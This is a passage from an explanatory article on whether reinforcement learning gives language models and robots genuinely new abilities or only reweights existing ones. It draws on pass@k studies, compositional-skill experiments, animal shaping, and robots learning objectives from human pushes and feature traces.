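Some behaviours, such as putting an empty cup on a shelf, are already common in the base policy and well covered by demonstrations. For these, more demonstrations and more rewards have much the same effect, making the policy more consistent.

Other behaviours are rare but reachable, such as the arm's nine smooth carries in two hundred runs. Li and Liu think people most often mistake this case for the creation of a new ability, because the success rate can rise so steeply. They suggest checking whether the base policy succeeds when given more attempts. They also think it unfair to compare reward training with imitation of ordinary demonstrations, since the reward has picked out rare successes that the demonstrations may lack. A fairer comparison would train the imitator on successes selected by the same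 scorer.

Some behaviours require several unlikely steps in a row. To pick up a playing card from a table, a robot might have to press on the card, slide it to the edge and then pinch it. If each step has a 0.1% chance, the robot will complete all three about once in a billion attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward for picking up the card.

In the formula, this is just another very small probability, but it has a different remedy, which is for the teacher to reward each step separately. Each step then starts at 0.1%, as the smooth carry did. At a β of 0.1, each could rise to about 96%, and the whole sequence to about 88%. The base policy and the strength of the penalty are unchanged, but the teacher has added knowledge of which steps lead towards the goal. Li and Liu list other ways past a barrier, including search methods that save promising partial attempts and tools that supply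 information the model lacks.

Finally, a behaviour may be unsupported, meaning that neither the demonstrations nor the policy's own attempts come near it. Rewards then have nothing to strengthen. Li and Liu think the learner might still acquire such a behaviour, but it would need new data, a different design or some other source of information.

### Testing the idea on small models

Li and Liu's paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments. They say accessible support has no single correct measure, so two researchers could draw its boundary in different places. Others have since tested parts of the idea.

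Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on two operations with five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 41785 becomes 17854. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 17854 becomes 47854. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. The models received a reward only if every step was correct.

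Copies of each model practised different things before reward training. The table gives the percentage of attempts at new problems that succeeded before and after it.

| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving the digit, plus 300 combined problems | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
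| Both operations, plus 100 combined problems | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both operations, plus 300 combined problems | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The three models that had practised both operations separately could do each one almost perfectly. But none of them solved any problem that combined the two in 9,600 attempts, and rewards did not help two of the three. A hundred combined examples were enough to change that. Having all the parts of a behaviour is evidently not enough if the learner never happens to combine them.

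Gemma's rise from zero to 47.6% is only an apparent exception, because the model could already solve a few problems before reward training. Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, though it had solved none of the test problems.

This result supports the selection view less than it may seem to. Gemma had a successful attempt to learn from on very few training problems, yet it later solved about half of the new ones. The formula treats each problem separately, as if success on one had no effect on the others. In a real network, the model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning from a success on one can make the right method more likely on another, even if the model has never used it there.

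*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a similar failure on a harder task. Four reinforcement learning methods learned nothing when the base model never succeeded, although all four worked when its initial success rate was about 20%. Two of the methods gave credit for intermediate steps, but they scored each step by how often the model went on to succeed from there, which it never did. Rewards for steps help such a model only if they contain information that its own failures don't.

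How a model begins an attempt also affects what it can achieve. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies language models that had almost stopped using some kinds of arithmetic solution after reward training. One model completed a requested kind of solution 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening. The model could still carry out much of the solution but had become unlikely to start it. Wu and colleagues also found losses when they counted the problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts.

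### Training that the formula doesn't describe

The formula assumes a KL penalty with a fixed reference policy. Without a penalty, as in SimpleVLA-RL, the ideal policy is the one that earns the most reward, however unlikely its behaviour was at the start. The limit on sampling still applies.

Other methods keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference policy with the latest policy. Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a billion, β is 0.1, and each round of training reaches the best policy for its current reference. The behaviour's probability rises to 0.002% in the first round, 33% in the second and more than 99.9% in the third. Each round only reweights what the previous policy did, but together the rounds move the policy far from where it began. A behaviour that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

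Huang and colleagues show that such resets can also prevent a failure that the formula doesn't capture. They constructed a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Under REINFORCE, the average reward rises steadily while the best answer becomes extremely rare, and training then takes an enormous number of steps to recover it. This can happen because a common answer with a fairly good reward gains probability faster than a less common answer with the best reward. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve has a strong effect only after the best answer has almost disappeared. Real training can therefore lose good behaviours that ideal selection would have made more common.

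The formula also applies only when the learner receives nothing but rewards, so it doesn't cover corrections. When a teacher guided the iCub from the ball to the cylinder, the software built a new policy from changed data instead of reweighting the old policy's behaviour.

Li and Liu calculate the reward each behaviour would need for reweighting to have the same effect as learning from a given set of demonstrations. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the behaviour's probability in the demonstrations and its probability in the base policy. If a teacher demonstrates something the base policy never does, the second probability is zero, and the reward would have to be infinite.

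## Where do the new attempts come from?

All three views share the premise that a reward can strengthen only what the learner tries, but they differ on how the learner comes to try something worth rewarding. Animal trainers faced the same problem long before anyone trained a robot, and they call their solution shaping.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced the method with pigeons. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot, a trainer first gives it food whenever it turns slightly towards the spot. When the bird turns that way often, the trainer holds back the food until it also moves towards the spot. The trainer then rewards only positions closer to the spot, then only forward movements of the head, and finally only a peck. Skinner noted that the finished act is very unlikely at the start and that its probability "may even be zero".

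The new attempts come from the bird, whose movements vary around whatever it has been doing lately. Once it spends most of its time near the spot, an ordinary head movement will sometimes bring its beak close to it, which almost never happened when the bird stood at the far end of the cage. The trainer chooses the order in which to reward the movements.

Rewarding an act stage by stage can save many attempts. Suppose an act has six stages, and an animal gets each one right by chance one time in ten. If the trainer rewards only the finished act, the animal needs a million tries on average to earn its first reward. If the trainer rewards each stage in turn, and the animal keeps doing what earned a reward, each stage takes about ten tries and the whole act about sixty.

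The figure of sixty tries is for a very quick learner. If the animal got each learned stage wrong one time in ten, it would need about 79 tries. If it needed twenty rewards to learn each stage, it would need up to about 1,200, which is still far fewer than a million.

However, it's easy to credit shaping with behaviour it didn't produce. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which a key lit up and grain then arrived, whatever the pigeon did. Nobody shaped the birds, but 68 of 70 pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Key pecking had been a standard example of behaviour that trainers build with rewards, but the pigeons started doing it without being rewarded for it. Similarly, someone who sees a language model give new kinds of answers after reward training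 could wrongly conclude that the rewards produced them.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers can check what a model can already do by letting it try each problem many times before any reward training. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with their reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The training had rewarded correct final answers, or programs that passed a set of tests. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model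 with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

The researchers also tracked one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

Yue and colleagues tried several ways of widening the search. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the trained model's sampling temperature, but neither change closed the gap. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because Korbak and his co-authors valued the penalty for preserving variety.

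By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger model, did much better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The small model therefore had room to learn more than it had in pretraining, and the new demonstrations added abilities that rewards alone had not.

### What a success in a thousand attempts means

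Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts per problem. Random guessing among those 30 answers would reach 98.7% after 128 attempts.

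Yue and colleagues looked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, this was true of five of the six problems they could judge. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar result from a random sample of outputs. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates some of the scores, but it doesn't fully explain why the base models overtook the trained ones.

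A behaviour may be missing from thousands of attempts and still be possible. So pass@k can show that a behaviour was within reach for a given number of attempts, but it can't prove that a behaviour was impossible.

Pass@k also mixes variety with reliability. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time and another solves half the problems every time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Someone with a program that checks answers would prefer the first model, while someone who has to trust a single answer might prefer the second because it is more predictable. A fall in pass@k after training hurts the first user but may not matter to the second.

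### Longer training and later tests

The best-known evidence against Yue and colleagues came from ProRL, another 2025 project. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the project's claim that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems its base model could not solve even with a very large number of attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested ProRL v2, a later version, along with 19 other released models. All 20 write out long reasoning before they answer, and each has a limit on how much it can write. An unfinished answer scores zero, so a model can raise its score just by finishing more often.

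Yang therefore divided each gain into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from reaching an answer within the limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often after finishing. "Reach" is the number of problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the number for which the trained model did the same. On physics problems, at the limits used in training, the average gains were 1.7 percentage points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL v2, the whole gain in physics came from finishing.

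Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem was unsolvable before training, since a model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will usually fail eight times in a row. Yang found 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, but only about five (3.5%) still counted as newly solvable after more attempts or a close reading. The main physics set excluded problems that one base model never solved, which limits how many newly solvable problems it could reveal, though Yang also checked 671 problems without that filter.

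Smaller studies have found the same trade-off. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

However, a fall in the total number of problems solved can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on the problems with the lowest success rates, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Yue and colleagues' totals are compatible with this, since they also found a few problems that only the trained model solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems a model becomes unable to solve during training,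 as well as its final score.

The effect may also depend on the stage of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training applied directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Both pass@1 and pass@1024 rose at first, then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. The paper attributes the early rise to reasoning patterns that were dormant after pretraining, so even this apparent expansion of what the model can do may be partly selection among behaviours it already had.

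The closest equivalent to shaping is a curriculum that matches the difficulty of the problems to what the model can currently do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares such a curriculum with ordinary reward training. Ordinary training left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, while the curriculum raised it above. The rewards were still only for correct answers, but the curriculum changed which problems the model practised on, and so which of its attempts could earn a reward.

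### Learning to combine known skills

Public benchmarks are also weak evidence in this dispute because nobody outside the company that trained a model knows exactly what was in its pretraining data. An answer that looks new may resemble something in that data. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave each function a meaningless name. One function removes repeated letters and another puts marks around each letter. Applying them to "aab" in that order gives «a»«b». Reversing the order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks now separate the two a's. To predict the result, a model has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

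The researchers first taught each function separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model that Song and colleagues also used. They then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model further in different ways. Some copies received rewards for correct answers, and another imitated its own correct answers (rejection fine-tuning). This is close to the comparison that Li and Liu consider fair. All the tests used functions that the model had not practised in the second stage.

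| Further training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own successes on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model rewarded on pairs of functions had never practised with three, yet it solved more than a quarter of the three-function problems. It also solved about 15% of the four-function problems, up from 1%.

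Here, more attempts did not help the base model catch up on the hard problems. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the base model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed new skills because they used problems the base models could already solve given many attempts. Lucky guesses are also less of a concern, since the answer is a whole string.

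Training on string functions also helped with a different task, making a target number from a set of numbers. A model that had learned the basics of that task solved about 17% of problems with three numbers, and 35% after being rewarded for combining string functions. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

In Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman's *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, rewards did not teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the task was arithmetic with symbols in place of numbers. When the demonstrations included two-part problems, rewards taught the model to solve problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part demonstrations, the same rewards brought no improvement.

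The two results may differ because the models practised on different problems. Yuan and colleagues rewarded answers to problems that combined two parts, which their base model could often solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three parts, so a model that had never combined anything may have had no successes to learn from. In Skinner's terms, they began with a later stage. Qu's experiments with digit strings fit this explanation, since rewards usually failed unless the model had already produced some combined answers.

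Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether rewards could produce a missing strategy. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forwards through the steps, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second. The researchers demonstrated one method or both, then gave rewards on longer problems. The table shows the percentage of those longer problems the model solved before and after reward training.

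| Demonstrated method | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

Rewards greatly improved a demonstrated method and taught the model when to use each method. But a model that had seen only one method didn't discover the other, even though the other would have earned many more rewards. This is the clearest result in favour of the selection view, though the training included a KL penalty and lasted at most 1,000 steps.

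Abdulsalam and colleagues trained for much longer and got a different result. They built a small model from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data, which consisted of puzzles where certain groups of letters can be replaced by a single letter, or the other way round. For example, one rule allows "dff" to become "b". They then rewarded the model whenever it reduced a long string to the correct single letter.

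The model could write only 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one replacement at a time would have exceeded that limit, so it had to find shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The pretraining data contained the two rules but no such shortcut.

At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. They overtook single replacements after about 12,500 rounds.

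A model that imitated its own successes improved faster at first but then stalled. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by looking at what each method learns from failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. An invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and in five of the six failures. Imitating the successes teaches the model the bad shortcut along with everything else in that attempt. Reward training that compares attempts within a group changes the shortcut's probability roughly in proportion to

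(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it)

which here is 1/2 − 5/6, or −1/3. The shortcut becomes less likely, although it appeared in a successful attempt. The failures therefore contain information that a learner discards if it keeps only its best attempts.

Earlier training also mattered. In one test, two models had seen single replacements equally often, but only the one that had also seen long runs of them went on to develop many shortcuts. Training with rewards built the shortcuts from pieces the model had already learned in a usable form during pretraining. The researchers had also, in effect, arranged the problems in stages, since most of the training problems fitted within the limit and the others exceeded it by only one or two replacements.

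They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. After reward training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. Before reward training, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut on seven of the nine circuits that tested for it, although no demonstration had contained the shortcut and no training problem had required it.

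Most work on more ordinary tasks also suggests that models need to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models rewarded for separate mathematical skills mastered them but usually failed problems that required two at once. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reward training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practising separate skills helps less with combined tasks.

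The type of combination matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the form of the calculations models used to reach a target number. After reward training, models could use forms they had not practised, but some lopsided ones remained unreliable.

A model that can look things up has another source of new attempts, because it can use each result to choose its next search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of texts. Reward training did not increase the range of problems the model could solve by reasoning alone. On problems where one search depended on the result of another, reward training increased the range by a net four problems, while imitating expert solutions reduced it by four. These numbers are very small, and the paper attributes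 the gain to reweighting because the base model already used the right sequence of searches occasionally.

### A proof that nobody had written

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal language models had disproved a conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The disproof was certainly absent from the model's human examples. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way to scale the grid that gives slightly more, and conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs is n^(1 + ε), where ε shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no arrangement could do much better than his.

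The model showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance one, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid is based on numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on mathematics and computer science, notes that the paper has no human co-authors, although a person ran the model and others checked the proof.

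The model can't have copied this proof, because nobody had written it, and most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true. Number theorists already knew the tools it uses, but the surprise was that those tools applied to a question about points in a plane. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In the same article, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI systems can keep working for longer than mathematicians, and in more difficult territory, without getting overwhelmed.

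So the proof is a new combination of existing parts, like the string functions and the letter shortcuts, but it was far harder to find. It shows that a trained model can go beyond every human example, but not how much of this came from feedback.

Pretraining could account for much of it, since a model trained on plenty of both geometry and number theory may be able to connect them without any reward training. Feedback could have taught the model to check its steps and drop ideas that fail. The model also searches while it answers, and can try and abandon many approaches in a single long attempt. OpenAI measured how the model's success rate on this problem changed with the computing it could use, but this varies only the search.

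To separate these influences, an experimenter would need to compare the same model before and after reward training. Both versions would work on the same open problems, chosen in advance because picking a problem after a model has solved it makes that model look better. Both would get the same total amount of text to write, since Yang's results show that a length limit can look like a difference in ability. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program would then judge the results, which would rule out lucky guesses.

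Suppose the trained version proves a theorem once in 100 attempts. If the base version does so once in 10,000, it could already find the proof, and rewards made success a hundred times more likely. If the base version fails in all of a million attempts, its success rate is probably below one in 330,000, and it is much more plausible that training built up the ability in stages, as it did with the letter puzzles. If both versions fail with short attempts and succeed with long ones, search explains most of the success.

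Another test would be to give the base version the central idea, replacing Erdős's numbers with richer number systems, and ask it to finish the proof. If it could, it had lacked the idea rather than the skill to carry it out. To measure how much pretraining contributed, someone would have to train another model without any algebraic number theory. Abdulsalam and colleagues could make that kind of change because their model was tiny, but doing so for a model that can settle a conjecture of Erdős's would be extremely expensive.

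## Can the learner represent what the teacher is correcting?

A good correction reduces how much the learner has to search for the right behaviour, but the learner still has to work out what the correction meant. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee over a laptop and someone shoves its arm sideways. The person means "keep away from the laptop", but the robot's sensors register only a force on some joints at one moment. If the robot just repeats the displacement, as the iCub did, the correction stops working when somebody moves the laptop.

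To avoid the laptop wherever it is, a robot has to infer what the person wants, and it can only do that in terms of things it measures. If none of its measurements involves the laptop, it will learn either nothing or something false from the shove.

### From a push to an objective

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way while the person is pushing and then return to the planned path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat a push as evidence that the plan, and therefore the objective behind it, was wrong.

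An objective here is a formula for scoring a whole path. It adds up features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height above the table, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁ × Φ₁ + w₂ × Φ₂ + …

The robot follows the highest-scoring path it can find. Engineers supply the features, and the robot learns the weights from pushes.

Because a push lasts only a moment, the software first estimates the whole path the person had in mind. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push, moving the neighbouring points too and leaving both ends in place. It then assumes that the person prefers the bent path, and looks for weights w that maximise

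w · (Φ_bent − Φ_planned) − ‖w − w_old‖² / (2α)

The first term favours weights that score the bent path above the planned one. The second discourages large changes, and α sets how much one push can alter the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule for updating them:

w_new = w_old + α × (Φ_bent − Φ_planned)

The planned path matters as much as the bent one, because the robot learns from the difference. (Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons, in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, also use both, treating the planned path as an example of what not to do.)

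Suppose the robot has two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and both weights start at zero. It also has a fixed preference for short paths, so it plans to go straight across the laptop. Someone pushes the arm sideways, and the cup dips slightly as it moves. With α at 1, the update looks like this:

| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
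| Closeness to the laptop | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Under the new weights, the planned path scores −0.54 and the bent path −0.17, so the robot will now accept a detour as long as the extra distance lowers the score by less than 0.37. It immediately replans the rest of the motion. It will also avoid a laptop in a different place, because the weight applies to closeness to the laptop, wherever it is.

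Losey and colleagues tried this with ten people with technical backgrounds and a seven-joint robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. People used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the arm that didn't learn. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable.

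The weight of −0.1 on height in the example is a mistake, since the person didn't care about height. People can rarely push a jointed arm in a way that changes only one feature, so Losey and colleagues tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most. In the example, this version would leave the weight on height at zero.

In a second study, twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a cup lower, and in one task also to hold it upright. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and to more accurate final weights when both features needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the arm was better at keeping the cup upright but worse at learning the right height. People used about the same amount of time and force with both versions.

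### When the relevant feature is missing

If the robot has no feature for closeness to the laptop, the only change it can measure from the same push is that the cup dipped by 0.1. It therefore gives height a weight of −0.1 and learns to carry cups lower. Its new plan may take the coffee straight across the laptop, nearer the keyboard than before. If the person pushes again and the cup dips again, the mistaken preference for carrying cups lower gets stronger. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because height is now the feature that changed most.

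More pushes can't fix this. The robot's motors could easily make a sideways detour, but whatever weight the robot gives to height, the detour makes the path longer without improving anything else in the score, so the robot will never choose it. A fixed set of features therefore limits what a teacher can convey, much as rewards can't strengthen a behaviour that the learner has zero probability of trying.

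Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a similar case, in which a person pushes a robot arm away from their body and the arm learns to move closer to the table. To try to detect such misunderstandings, they assumed that people don't waste effort, so someone who wants the cup lower will push it down. If a hard sideways push lowers the cup only slightly, the person was probably trying to change something else.

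The software compares the actual push u with u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. From these it calculates

confidence = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of joints the person can push against. Suppose a sideways push of strength 5 lowers the cup as far as a straight downward push of strength 1 would have done. For a seven-joint arm, the confidence is 7 / (2 × 24), or about 0.15. A slightly crooked downward push of strength 1.2 with the same effect gives 7 / (2 × 0.44), or about 8.

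To find out what confidence values to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm once each to change its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of its cup. They then recalculated the confidence with different features hidden from the robot. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct. But pushes aimed at a hidden feature also changed the visible ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong things from those pushes.

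The final version of the method shrinks each update according to the estimated probability that the push concerned a feature the robot has. In a user study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The method ended up with significantly less error than ordinary updating in the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, and did equally well in the two where the robot had it. People also reported having to undo fewer things the robot had wrongly learned.

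But caution doesn't teach the robot what the person meant. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, however confident it is that it has misunderstood. Participants' judgments of how well the robot did the task they wanted didn't differ significantly between the methods.

The test can also miss a misunderstanding. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm from a cupboard to a table while keeping a cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. The software correctly assigned low confidence to every explanation.

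When people began from a different position, however, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the software inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This was wrong, but the software cannot distinguish a wrong explanation from a right one when both fit the data.

The software can also underrate valid demonstrations. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the table immediately and stays there, so a natural demonstration looked careless. Given all 12 demonstrations, though, the software identified the right objective.

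### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot detects that it can't explain a push, it can ask for help. One option is to ask for full demonstrations and have a neural network learn a new objective from them. But a person who is careful with a laptop never carries coffee over it, so the demonstrations contain little data about the space above the laptop, which is what the robot most needs to learn about.

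Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ask the person to teach the feature separately. The person places the robot's hand directly over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The recording of this movement is called a feature trace. The person gives several, starting at different heights and moving in different directions.

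A neural network then learns to give every position a value between 0 and 1 that should fall along each trace. It learns from pairs of positions within a trace, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which Christiano and his co-authors used to compare clips. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in these experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,000 comparisons. Extra comparisons teach the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same final value. The software then adds the new feature to the objective and sets its weight using the original push, which the expanded objective can now account for.

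The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks, each depending on a feature the robot lacked: distance from the table, distance from a laptop or distance from a person. They compared it with a network that had the known features and learned from demonstrations, which were longer than the traces, at 61 positions on average. Even so, the objectives learned from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data and led to better paths.

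In a user study, 12 people new to the method gave ten traces for each of the three features in a simulator. Their features were somewhat less accurate than the researchers' own, but the difference was not statistically significant. Objectives built on their features still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, all participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot by instinct may find it harder to name the feature they were correcting, especially if it is something like "comfort".

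This method adds a feature that the robot's objective lacked, so the robot can produce behaviours that no weighting of the old features could. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) later extended the approach to cases where people teach the robot each feature separately before teaching the combined objective.

The new feature still has to come from what the robot senses, as it did for the block-stacking agent that could learn "maroon" but not "heavy". More sensor readings can also make learning harder. The arm's raw data included 27 coordinates for its joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand. When Bobu and colleagues trained on positions and orientations together, the network picked up accidental correlations, such as the wrist tending to turn as the arm moves away. They therefore reported results for networks trained on only one of the two,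 which in effect gave the robot advance information about whether the missing feature involved the hand's position or its orientation.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Accidental correlations are hard to avoid when people can teach only by moving the robot. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup. The same motion may also take the arm further from the table's edge and change its posture. More traces of the same kind won't show which of these changes the person meant to teach.

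In October 2026, Ngui, McBeth and Amato proposed in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that people could correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. The same motion plays back in extended reality, where a person can handle virtual objects, and the person moves the laptop until the motion becomes acceptable. This edit doesn't change the arm's path, speed or posture, or the cup's position, so none of these can explain the correction.

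Ngui and colleagues compared four networks: the one from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a relational model, and two graph models. The relational model received each object's type, its properties, such as "open" or "fragile", and its position relative to the robot's hand. The graph models had to infer the relations between objects.

When there was only a laptop to avoid, all four models learned the feature from traces in which the robot moved. When a cup stood beside the laptop, all four instead learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been, even after the laptop had moved. From traces in which the laptop moved, the relational model learned something close to the right feature. The graph models avoided too wide an area, and the older network failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

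The older network received the same scene edits as the relational model, so better feedback was not enough to help it. The relational model's input contains only relative positions, so an edit that moves the laptop ten centimetres to the left changes it in the same way as a trace that moves the hand ten centimetres to the right. The older network would have had to learn this equivalence from a few traces.

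In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. People can convey that condition by moving the arm only if the learner's input includes whether the cup is open. The older network lacked this input and learned the same rule for both cups. The graph models learned to handle the closed cup almost perfectly after training on additional traces that marked its position as unimportant.

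The researchers made all the traces themselves and specified the objects' properties by hand, so it is not yet clear how well other people would choose their edits. A scene edit can also be ambiguous. Someone who moves the laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from the cup, and the learner then has to decide which distance mattered.

### Do large pretrained models already have the features?

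All these robots started with only a few features. A vision-language-action model has trained on huge numbers of images and sentences, and can presumably already tell a laptop from a vase. One could therefore argue that missing features are a problem of small, hand-built systems, and that larger models will solve it.

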